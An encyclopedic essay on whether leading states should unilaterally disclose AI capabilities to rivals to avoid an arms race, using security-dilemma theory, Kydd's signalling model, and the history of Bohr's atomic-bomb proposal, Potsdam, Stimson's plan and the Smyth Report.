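# Unilateral disclosure to rivals as a way to head off an AI arms race

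## The argument for telling a rival, and the argument against

Unilateral disclosure means voluntarily giving a rival information without a prior agreement that the rival will give something back. The idea dates back at least to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Allied leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb. For artificial intelligence, the proposal is that a state or company in the lead should tell its rivals what its systems can do. Supporters hope this will head off an arms race, in which each side builds up mainly because the other does or is expected to. Opponents think disclosure helps the rival make progress and may frighten it into moving faster. Both sides draw on theories of international relations developed during and after the Cold War.

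### Why telling might help

The case for disclosure starts from the security dilemma, described in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety leave other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a navy large enough to keep a country's shipping lanes open is also large enough to raid another country's coast.

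In an invented example, two countries, Norland and Sudria, do not want to attack each other. Norland trains an AI system to find flaws in the software of its own power grid so that engineers can fix them. The same system could find flaws in Sudria's grid. Officials in Sudria see a large new data centre and get no explanation, so they set up a team to prepare cyberattacks. Norland's officials learn of the team, decide that they were right to worry, and double the size of the system.

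Secrecy feeds an arms race. A planner in Sudria who cannot see what Norland has must still choose a budget, and guessing too low looks more dangerous than guessing too high. So the planner assumes the worst and builds for it. Norland sees the build-up but not the fear behind it, and assumes the worst in return. This loop is hard to escape with AI because outsiders can observe so little. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they would planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to.

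*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several sides of the question. Sarah Kreps's chapter comes closest to the case for openness. She argues that miscalculation comes much more from uncertainty than from capability itself, so the dangerous time is the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). She proposes moderate openness: publishing test results, the amount of computing power in use, and descriptions of models, while keeping the designs private. She also wants development to go faster, which many supporters of disclosure would not accept, and she grants that a state that opens up alone may be at a disadvantage.

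Disclosure is supposed to break the loop in two ways. It gives Sudria a more accurate estimate of Norland's capability, and it suggests that Norland means no harm, since an enemy would presumably have kept quiet. People who argue for openness often treat these as a single effect, but either can happen without the other. Norland might show convincingly that its system is weaker than Sudria feared, while Sudria still thinks Norland would attack if it could. Or Norland might share a tool for keeping AI systems under control, which would give Sudria some evidence of Norland's intentions but almost none of how strong Norland's own systems are.

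Correcting an estimate ends a race only if a wrong estimate was driving it. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, separates conflicts that feed on misperception from those that stem from the security dilemma itself, where a state knows that its measures threaten others and takes them anyway. In the second kind of conflict, Sudria may understand Norland's forces accurately and still need to counter them. Honest disclosure now also cannot guarantee how a state will behave later. Jervis thought inspection useful because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers, but even perfect inspection cannot rule out that the other side will develop aggressive aims afterwards.

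### When a disclosure shows goodwill

Sudria has good reason to discount friendly words, because a hostile Norland would say them too. It needs a costly signal, an act that shows peaceful intent because a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to do it. Suppose Norland's AI finds fifty unknown flaws in the software that Sudria's banks run on, and Norland sends Sudria the list. If Norland were planning an attack, it would be giving up fifty ways in, but it loses little if it has no such plans. A press release announcing that Norland's model has the world's top score on a hacking test is different, because a hostile Norland would be glad to publish it to intimidate. The press release may improve Sudria's estimate of Norland's capability, but it should barely change Sudria's view of Norland's intentions.

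The political scientist Andrew Kydd formalized this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Its central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) give a version with simple numbers in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Each country is benign or hostile and knows only its own type. A benign country gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it cheats a partner who cooperates. These two payoffs are reversed for a hostile country. Either type loses 1 if it cooperates and the partner cheats, and gets 0 if both cheat.

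Let *t* be the probability that a benign country assigns to its partner also being benign, and suppose that benign partners cooperate and hostile ones cheat. In a single round, cooperating is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*) and cheating is worth *t*, so the country cooperates only if *t* is at least one half. If *t* is lower than that for both countries, they end up in a race even though both are benign.

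Kydd's way out is to play a smaller round first, with every payoff multiplied by some fraction *a*, and to let each side judge the other by what it does there. The stakes have to fall in a certain range:

- A hostile country that cheats at once expects 2*at*, and nothing later, because it has given itself away. If it pretends to be friendly it expects *a*(2*t* − 1) now and 2*t* from cheating in the big round. It therefore shows its colours early whenever *a* is at least 2*t*.
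- A benign country that cooperates expects *a*(3*t* − 1) now and 2*t* later. If it cheats it expects *at* and nothing later. With *t* below one half, it takes the risk as long as *a* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

The upper limit is always above the lower one, so some first step is workable however little the two sides trust each other. With *t* at 0.2, the first round should carry between 40% and about 67% of the full stakes. With *t* at 0.1, the range is 20% to 25%, which leaves a government very little room to misjudge. The lesson for disclosure would be to begin with something small that a hostile state would still hate to give up.

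Offensive realists, who hold that states must always plan for the worst in each other, doubt that governments can find such a step in practice. They say that if a gesture is safe enough for a frightened state to risk, a hostile state can safely fake it. Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, and the results partly supported each side. Signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted, and worked best at moderate stakes. But people cooperated markedly less than the theory predicts, pairs of benign players still often ended up competing, and low initial trust did much more damage than predicted. Cabinets may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but there is little obvious reason to expect a cabinet that includes generals to be more trusting.

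### Why telling might backfire

All of this assumes that the rival is afraid. Jervis contrasted that view with its opposite in a 1976 book, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from a 2017 course on American foreign policy, summarises the two. In the spiral model, one side punishes or threatens the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other side, frightened or angry, grows more aggressive, and the first concludes that it was too gentle. In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions, the other takes them for weakness and asks for more, and when the first side finally issues a real warning, nobody believes it.

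Suppose Norland cuts off Sudria's supply of AI chips to teach it restraint, and Sudria decides that war is coming and spends heavily on its own chip factories. This is a spiral, and frank talk might have prevented it. Now suppose instead that Sudria has planned for years to seize a disputed strait. Norland tries to calm things down by revealing that its AI-guided coastal defences won't work for another eighteen months, and Sudria responds by invading earlier than it had planned.

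Which model fits depends on the rival. The handout suggests looking at factors such as whether the other state is an aggressor and knows it, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether the concession adds to its power to take more. The last two weigh against giving AI know-how to a great power. The parallel is imperfect, since the handout is about giving way to demands and a rival may not have demanded any information. Still, misjudging the rival can do enormous harm. Jervis, who did much to make the spiral model respectable, warned that people alert to the security dilemma are more likely to mistake an aggressor for a nervous defender of the status quo, and gave British policy towards Hitler as his example.

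Disclosure can also do harm when the rival has no aggressive plans. It can help the rival catch up or choose targets for an attack. Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues discusses preventive attack, meaning a strike to stop a competitor's AI programme before it succeeds. Possible targets include laboratories, chip factories, power supplies and individual researchers. Mueller counts openness among the ways to reassure a rival, but notes that sharing technology and being open about its development will tend to improve the rival's ability to attack.

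Making a disclosure believable tends to make this worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, discusses an argument by the arms control scholars Coe and Vaynman that treaties often fail because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is milder for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because work on it would probably look different from ordinary civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about AI in general. They argue that its civilian and military uses are so alike and so mixed together that checking on one means looking into the other. A state that discloses voluntarily can at least choose what to show, but its rival knows this and will wonder what was left out.

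Disclosure calms a rival only if the rival had overestimated the discloser's capabilities, and the truth may be worse than the rival thought. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this complacency, though bad for safety, lowers the risk of preventive war. Telling these policymakers what a system can really do might end their complacency. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study from the research groups GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how the United States could convince other nations that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The hardest case it considers is one where everyone is certain that the United States alone will get powerful new capabilities. Restraint is easier to make credible when there is realistic uncertainty about American capabilities and intentions. A frank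 account of a large lead could remove that helpful uncertainty.

The case for disclosure therefore depends less on whether openness is good in general than on the particular rival, the particular secret, and the size of the leader's lead. Jervis observed that states that can survive being cheated can wait and see, while vulnerable ones must react to the first sign of menace. By that reasoning, a state with a comfortable lead is best placed to disclose, unless losing even a little of that lead would be decisive.

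### What a disclosure hands over, and on what terms

"Telling a rival about AI" covers acts with very different risks. A disclosure can reveal that a capability *exists*, as when a company announces that its model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Even this helps a competitor, who now knows that the capability is possible and worth paying for. A disclosure can also reveal the capability's *level*, meaning how often the model succeeds, against which defences, and at what price per attempt. It can reveal the *method*, for example the training data and procedure that produced the skill. Or it can hand over the *capability itself*, which for AI usually means the model's weights, the file of numbers that anyone with enough computers can copy and run.

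Telling a rival that a capability exists and how advanced it is does most to correct the rival's estimate. Sharing the method or the model itself may be more convincing, because a rival can try out a method or run a model but has to take a bare announcement on trust. But this sharing also causes most of the proliferation harm, because it can help the rival or third parties build the capability. The exception is a method or tool that makes AI safer without making it much stronger. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away solutions to that problem, and that doing so would signal a wish to cooperate.

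The terms of the exchange also matter, because evidence that a negotiated exchange worked is weak support for telling a rival first without an agreement. If the United States told China about a forthcoming training run and asked for nothing, the disclosure would be unilateral. If China then described a run of its own, still with no agreement between them, the disclosure would be reciprocated. If the two governments first agreed to report their runs to each other, it would be negotiated. Real proposals tend to move from less formal exchanges to more formal ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out stages in which the two countries open secure channels and notify each other before large training runs, and only later move from voluntary transparency to structured commitments and verified limits.

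### The rivalry in December 2026

American companies build the most capable AI models, and Chinese developers follow closely. Politicians in Washington describe this as a race. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. American policy has been less consistent than the rhetoric. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and now allows Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. It is less clear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if the American story of a race takes hold. They base this judgement on China's public statements and actions, which would look much the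 same if it had a well-hidden programme. The two governments held talks about AI during 2026.

### Four questions to ask of any disclosure

Neither theory can settle in advance which kind of rival a state faces, so the historical record has to carry a good deal of the weight. Four questions make cases as far apart as the atomic bomb and a 2026 AI model comparable:

1. What did the disclosing side reveal: existence, level, method or possession?
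2. Could the rival check it without trusting the one who told?
3. What did the rival do next, and would it have done so anyway? A rival that speeds up its own work after learning of another's progress (pursuit, for short) counts against disclosure only if the news was what moved it.
4. What did the disclosure cost, in lost lead, in exposed targets, and in knowledge that reached third parties?

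## Niels Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark to Britain in the autumn of 1943. There he learned that the Americans and British were building an atomic bomb and had got much further than he had thought possible. He joined the project and, with the private agreement of Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of it, began to urge that someone talk to Stalin before the bomb was ready. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, described Bohr's thinking in The New York Review of Books in 1964. Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and knew enough about Russia to be sure that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not outlast the war. He expected an enormous arms race to follow.

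### What Bohr wanted Stalin to hear

Bohr set out his proposal in a memorandum to President Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944 and added to it on 24 March 1945. He later published long passages of both in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He argued that the American and British lead could not last, because the project had turned out smaller than expected and researchers kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material. Without an agreement to control that material, a temporary advantage would give way to "a perpetual menace to human security". Control would require states to open their factories and military preparations to each other, which none would do without a guarantee of common security. No state could judge whether the others were sincere until they all began discussing what each would concede, and Bohr thought the side in the lead should start that discussion.

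Bohr asked for very little in that first step. In the 1945 addendum, he suggested that governments need only ask each other what attitude they would take if the known prospects of atomic physics came true on a scale that called for exceptional action. Taken literally, this question would not reveal that a bomb project existed. In Oppenheimer's firmer version, Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, should talk to Stalin about the problems ahead and the need for common responsibility and an open world. No one would explain the bomb in public unless it worked and the two sides had reached an understanding. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to govern nuclear weapons, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) read Bohr as proposing that the United States inform the Soviet Union of the project and open negotiations.

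In all of these versions, Bohr would have revealed that the project existed and that its owners wanted to control the result, but not how to build a bomb. Fuller information would come later, under an agreement binding both sides. His proposal was therefore a small unilateral disclosure meant to start a much larger negotiated one. Zaidi and Dafoe note that he gave no specifics for the larger one on stages, verification, existing facilities or raw materials, although he did argue in 1945 that inspection would be easier because making the explosive material required an unusual industrial effort.

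Bohr thought timing mattered because the same disclosure would come across differently a year later. In 1944 the Soviet Union was an ally and no country had a bomb to threaten others with. He warned in March 1945 that if the Americans waited until other countries were well advanced with their own preparations, the approach might look like "an attempt at coercion". Telling the Soviets in 1944 would have been a credible sign of good intentions because it meant giving up the chance of surprise. After a successful test, even a hostile America would have had good reason to mention the bomb, so doing so would have been weaker evidence of goodwill.

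Bohr also understood that news of progress spurs rivals on. In a letter to Roosevelt on 7 September 1944, reproduced in the Soviet physics journal article *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), he wrote that any leak about American success, however scanty, had probably already made other countries intensify their efforts. Bohr saw this as a reason to talk soon, since the rivals already had the alarming news but no reassurance. An opponent could fairly answer that a statement from the president would spur them on more than rumours had.

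### Churchill and Roosevelt say no

Roosevelt first heard of Bohr's ideas early in 1944 from Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, and sent back encouragement for Bohr to take to London. The Soviet embassy there had a letter for Bohr from the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, inviting him to work in Russia. Bohr declined politely and concluded that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems.

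Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May went badly. Churchill bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr had little chance to speak. Six days later Bohr tried to repair the damage with a letter, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation has published as *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944). In it he praised Anglo-American friendship and referred delicately to "an eventual competition", but he never mentioned the Soviet Union, and a reader who did not already know what he wanted would have been unlikely to learn it from the letter. Churchill had a different plan in any case. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, an official American history, he feared "the threat from the east" and hoped that an Anglo-American monopoly on the bomb would secure the peace.

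Roosevelt received Bohr on 26 August, and Bohr came away greatly encouraged. Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and initialled a short note on "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project. In the first paragraph of *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the two leaders reject the suggestion that "the world should be informed" with a view to international control, and add that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". In the second, they agree to keep working together after the war. In the third and last, they call for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to make sure he leaks nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

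Oppenheimer pointed out that Churchill and Roosevelt had rejected something Bohr never proposed. They refused to inform the world, but Bohr had wanted only a private conversation with one government. Churchill would surely have rejected that too, though it is less certain that Roosevelt would have. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he and Cherwell defended Bohr, but the suspicion ended Bohr's communication with the president.

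Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park note to any of his advisers. According to the editors' notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, responsible American officials had no authenticated copy after he died in April 1945 and had to ask the British for a photograph. Harry Truman became president without knowing that Roosevelt had considered and rejected telling the Russians about the bomb.

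### What Truman told Stalin at Potsdam

A version of the idea came back in June 1945. The Interim Committee, a group of senior officials whom Secretary of War Henry Stimson had appointed to advise on the bomb, recommended that Truman tell the Soviets that the United States was working on an atomic bomb and expected to use it against Japan. The committee said he might also suggest later talks on making the weapon "an aid to peace". Oppenheimer and other scientists had urged this. But Stimson became more cautious after seeing Soviet rule close up at the Potsdam conference in July. In a paper now in the State Department's published records, he advised Truman to "go slowly in any disclosures" until the Soviet Union put its promised constitutional freedoms into effect.

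On 24 July, after the day's session, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not offer talks. The historian David Holloway describes conflicting accounts of Stalin's response in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Truman remembered Stalin hoping that the Americans would use the weapon against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, heard only "Thank you". Stalin's interpreter said that Stalin just nodded.

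Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of "unusual" force, and gave him nothing he could check. Stalin already knew more than that, because Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device in July, with an expected yield of five kilotons. Three Soviet participants later wrote that Stalin reacted by talking of speeding up his own project. But the decree that made the bomb a crash programme came on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, and the bombing seems a much stronger reason for it than Truman's hint. The hint gave away no useful knowledge, but it also won no goodwill, and it may have done some harm by showing Stalin that his ally was still holding back.

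### Stimson's second attempt

By September Stimson had changed his mind again. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he wrote that the United States could not use the bomb to pressure the Soviet Union into liberalising. If Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and make an all-out effort to match them. Whether that effort took four years or twenty mattered less to him than whether the Soviets were willing partners when it succeeded. Stimson was describing the spiral model three decades before Jervis's book. He conceded that the United States would be gambling on Soviet good faith and might help the Soviets get the bomb "a little sooner".

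Stimson proposed going directly to Moscow after consulting the British, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a scheme that came out of a conference of many small nations. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed that none would use one without the others' consent. The plan also included an exchange of commercial and humanitarian benefits. Only the offer itself was unilateral, since almost everything in the plan depended on the other countries' agreement. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, noted in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that the plan did not include revealing the secret procedures for producing bombs.

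The cabinet met on 21 September, Stimson's last day in Washington, and spent much of the meeting discussing whether to give away the secret of the bomb. *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*, the official notes held by the Truman Library, records Stimson answering that there was no secret to give, since it "will give itself away". Fred Vinson, the Treasury secretary, led the opposition. He asked whether the United States would be giving everything and receiving nothing. He recalled that the country had scrapped warships after the First World War and stayed unprepared until Japan attacked, and he feared that sharing the bomb would end support for a large army, navy and air force. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to "carry a big stick", and Clinton Anderson, the agriculture secretary, leaned the same way. Truman had to point out that he was considering sharing only scientific knowledge,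 not industrial methods, and only in exchange for the same.

Stimson lost the argument even though six of those present said plainly that they agreed with him and only three opposed him. Three more wanted a delay or further study. But James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who would have had to carry out the policy, was in London. State Department minutes from October record that Byrnes had "begged" Stimson not to recommend international consultation. His view was closest to that of General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, who thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Later that month, according to State Department notes of a talk with Oppenheimer, Byrnes raised a better objection. He said that any scheme would depend on free inspection, and that American officials had little hope of learning what was happening in Russia when they could not even find out what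 was going on in Romania and Bulgaria.

The United States never made the direct approach to the Soviet Union that Stimson wanted. In December Byrnes took a proposal for a United Nations commission to Moscow, but Holloway describes the talks as little more than a discussion about scheduling. Holloway found it striking that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments never discussed what the bomb meant for them. Stimson may have been too late anyway, because Stalin's crash programme had begun three weeks before Stimson signed the memorandum.

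The talks that did follow, on the Baruch Plan, failed within months. An American committee had proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan in June 1946, added punishments that no Security Council veto could block. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this would have made the Soviets reveal secrets before the Americans gave up anything comparable. The Soviets proposed a ban instead, with all bombs to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes, and that by mid-1946 both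 sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

### From one secret to an open world

Bohr concluded from the deadlock that control had failed because openness had been treated as one clause among many. In 1948 he urged George Marshall, then secretary of state, to offer the Soviet Union immediate, mutual openness, with access to "information, of any kind desired". In June 1950 he made the case publicly in his open letter. By then the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb and Truman had announced work on a far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

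In 1944 Bohr had wanted Roosevelt to have one private conversation about one weapon. The open world he proposed in the letter went much further, making social conditions, technical enterprises and military preparations in every country common knowledge. He now also thought the offer was worth making even if it was refused, because a government that turned down openness would be confessing a lack of confidence in its own cause. That makes the offer sound more like a public challenge than reassurance, and a suspicious Soviet leader could easily read it as propaganda.

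Openness would also have required the Soviet Union to give up much more than the United States. Bohr admitted that lifting the barriers would demand greater changes from countries building new social structures in "temporary seclusion", a tactful description of Stalin's Russia. The American government had less to lose because it already published a great deal. The same imbalance was a problem again with the Open Skies proposal of 1955.

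### What Stalin already knew

The Soviet Union was learning about the bomb long before anyone proposed to tell it. Holloway says that a British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941 through John Cairncross, a Soviet agent. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, concluded that there must be a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to demand a Soviet one. The physicist Rudolf Peierls retells this story in his 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb essentially copied its design.

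The Soviet leaders were well informed about the American project but, surprisingly, felt no urgency even as the first test approached, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's research. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the reports were a trap to make the country waste its resources. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. In May, Beria and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, asked for just 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, most of them in mining and construction.

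Espionage therefore removes one common objection to Bohr's proposal, since telling Stalin that the project existed could hardly have given away a secret he already had. But it also leaves little reason to hope that information alone would have calmed him. Disclosure might even have sped up the Soviet programme. If Roosevelt had told Stalin about the bomb in the autumn of 1944, he would have confirmed the intelligence reports that Beria distrusted, and the crash programme might have begun up to a year earlier. Bohr could not have weighed this risk, because he did not know what Beria thought.

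Disclosure did risk speeding up the Soviet bomb program, but probably only by a matter of months, much like the "little sooner" that Stimson was prepared to accept. The Soviet Union was still fighting Germany, and in August 1945 it did not know where its uranium would come from. It did not find the large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied until 1946, and an earlier order from Stalin could not have supplied that ore before it was found.

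### Would telling him have changed anything?

Even if disclosure had told Stalin little about the bomb, it might have changed his view of his allies, because he knew what they were building and that they were keeping it from him. Holloway thinks that a frank statement before Hiroshima might have reduced some of the damage the bomb did to American-Soviet relations. He has in mind something close to the Interim Committee's statement, which would have said that the United States was working on the bomb, knew that the Soviet Union was too, planned to use it against Japan, and needed to talk with the Soviets about what came afterwards. He calls this a better move than the one Truman made, but then doubts it, because Stalin would probably have taken the statement as a threat from a country that had something he lacked.

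Holloway began his research sharing Bohr's view that telling the Soviet Union about the bomb could help head off an arms race, but he ended by giving it up. In passages that Carnegie Quarterly quotes from his book, he argues that Stalin "would still have wanted a bomb" even if the Americans had informed him, because he feared the American monopoly. Telling Stalin about the bomb would not have ended that monopoly. Even if Truman had renounced all atomic threats, the United States would still have had the bombs, and Stalin would have counted them in the balance of power.

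Soviet records support the same conclusion. Holloway's essay for the Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, uses Stalin's files to show that he approved language on international inspection in late 1946. Holloway warns against reading this as a wish for agreement, because Stalin was also trying to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counter-proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Peierls thought Stalin would not have accepted even a Baruch Plan that kept the veto. The historian Alex Wellerstein wonders in *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture" (1946)* (2012) whether international control was "a pipe dream from the start".

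Others believe that the Americans missed a chance. *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, an essay posted on the blog Omnilogy in 2020, claims that the Soviet Union and the United States "might well have reached an agreement" to curb the spread of nuclear weapons had Truman followed the advice of Stimson and his ally Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Shortly before he died, Anderson, the minister who had backed Bohr in London, told Oppenheimer that he had never accepted the rejection of Bohr's advice. Nothing Oppenheimer knew of Stalin gave him "any shred of hope", but he thought that following Bohr's advice would at least have cured Americans of their delusions about how well secrecy worked.

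The sceptics have the better evidence for 1945 and 1946, when the bomb had already destroyed two cities and Stalin had ordered his own. Their evidence is less relevant to 1944, when Bohr wanted to act, and there is no way to test what would have happened if Roosevelt had been more open that year. It seems almost certain that Stalin would have built a bomb anyway. Bohr's proposal could still have slowed the later buildup to tens of thousands of weapons, but none of the Soviet documents Holloway describes shows that it would have.

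The hydrogen bomb is one example of how Stalin's government treated official news and stolen news differently. Fuchs had passed on American ideas for the weapon by 1948, and Moscow responded by setting up two design groups. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead, but Beria, busy with the first atomic test, did nothing. At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, telling Stalin that the enemy would soon have a powerful new weapon and that the Soviet Union needed one too. Stalin signed them in late February, less than four weeks after the announcement. Beria was no longer occupied with the atomic test, which may explain part of the speed. Truman also offered no talks with his announcement, whereas Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb in order to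 offer talks.

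## The Smyth Report and Atoms for Peace: the cost of publishing nuclear knowledge

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a history of how it had made the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of the physics department at Princeton, wrote the history, which soon became known as the Smyth Report. A year earlier, the government's leaders had rejected Niels Bohr's proposal to tell Stalin about the project privately. Now anyone could read about it, including Stalin. Eight years later, President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. These two episodes are the main evidence on how much disclosure contributes to proliferation.

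### Why General Groves approved

Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, cared a great deal about secrecy but favoured publication. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, finds two motives for publishing the report. Bush and his fellow science administrator James Conant thought the public could not make sensible decisions about atomic energy without some basic facts. Groves wanted to limit leaks, because about 500,000 people had worked on the project and many would want to talk after Hiroshima. The report made clear what they could discuss, and disclosing anything else might bring prosecution under the Espionage Act.

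Stimson was doubtful. His diary for 1 August, transcribed by the bookseller Ptak (2008), describes a long debate in his office. Everyone there would have preferred to publish nothing if they could have stopped independent scientists from making reckless statements. Groves had decided that a careful official account was "the lesser evil", and his caution on other matters impressed Stimson. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed by the draft but came to accept the same argument. Truman gave final approval on 9 August.

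The people in these discussions asked only how much the report would help the Soviet Union, and none expected it to reassure the Soviets. The Smyth Report is therefore a good test of the harm publication can do, but it offers little evidence about whether openness can reassure a rival.

### What Smyth could print

Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman drew up the first rules for declassifying information about the bomb. Smyth could include a fact only if it helped readers understand the project or was useful to science. It also had to meet one of these conditions:

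- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out once they knew that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- Fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Smyth could therefore explain the physics and outline how the Americans had made the explosive material. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. A bomb-maker must either concentrate it or use a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Smyth described four ways of concentrating uranium as well as the plutonium route, but he left out most of the metallurgy, much of the chemistry and nearly all the work on the bomb's mechanism. He warns at the start of the bomb chapter in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that security limits what he can discuss.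 Wellerstein thinks the book explains everything except how to make a bomb, though it seems to explain that too.

The rules had a weakness because they measured how hard each fact would be to discover by itself, while a country starting from nothing has to discover hundreds of facts without a plan that connects them. Groves thought the general plan wasn't worth hiding because it would be too easy to piece together from newspapers. Some critics at the time thought the plan was more important to hide than the details, since a country that knew the plan would discover the details as it went along.

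### The value of knowing that it can be done

Smyth defended the report in 1962 in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*. He wrote that "the great disclosure" was that an atomic bomb could be made, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed this. Physicists around the world had known the basic principles by 1940, but they did not know whether anyone could turn them into a practical weapon.

That fact alone can decide whether a government starts a programme. Suppose a finance minister values a bomb at ten billion roubles, and the programme would cost four billion. If the minister puts the chance of success at 30%, the expected return is three billion and the programme looks like a waste of money. Once another country has exploded a bomb, the chance looks close to 100% and the expected return rises to nearly ten billion, even though the minister has learned no physics or engineering.

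Knowing which methods worked saves money in a different way. The Americans built several kinds of plant at once because they could not tell which would succeed. A poorer country that can afford only one would rather know which process to choose than have exact drawings for one that may fail. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, thought the Smyth Report invaluable to newcomers for this reason, although he thought the Americans had been wise to publish it.

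Such guidance can also mislead. Smyth described how the Americans had abandoned the centrifuge, a machine that concentrates uranium by spinning it as a gas. German and Soviet scientists working in the Soviet Union later developed a much better centrifuge, and its descendants are now the standard way to enrich uranium.

### How the Soviet programme used the report

Soviet typesetters had a Russian translation of the Smyth Report ready by mid-November 1945. A railway publishing house issued about 30,000 copies on 30 January 1946, and they went to scientists and engineers throughout the bomb programme. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin compared the report's value with that of the documents Soviet spies had stolen. The spies had supplied about 1,000 pages of highly relevant material, but Beria, who now ran the programme, let very few people see it. Even the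 heads of large laboratories had to sign a promise not to spread what they read. The stolen papers were incomplete and often out of date, and none showed how large the factories had to be. Beria also distrusted the spies' reports, so he set up parallel laboratories to check everything.

The Smyth Report had none of these problems. Beria could give it to anyone, and Gordin says that published American material supplied most of what the programme needed, including how many plants to build, the order of the processes and what factory workers had to know. The spies' most important contribution was to reveal that a plutonium bomb had to squeeze its core from all sides, which the report had left out. This information came from Fuchs and Ted Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, as in a gun, but plutonium goes off too early for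 this to work.

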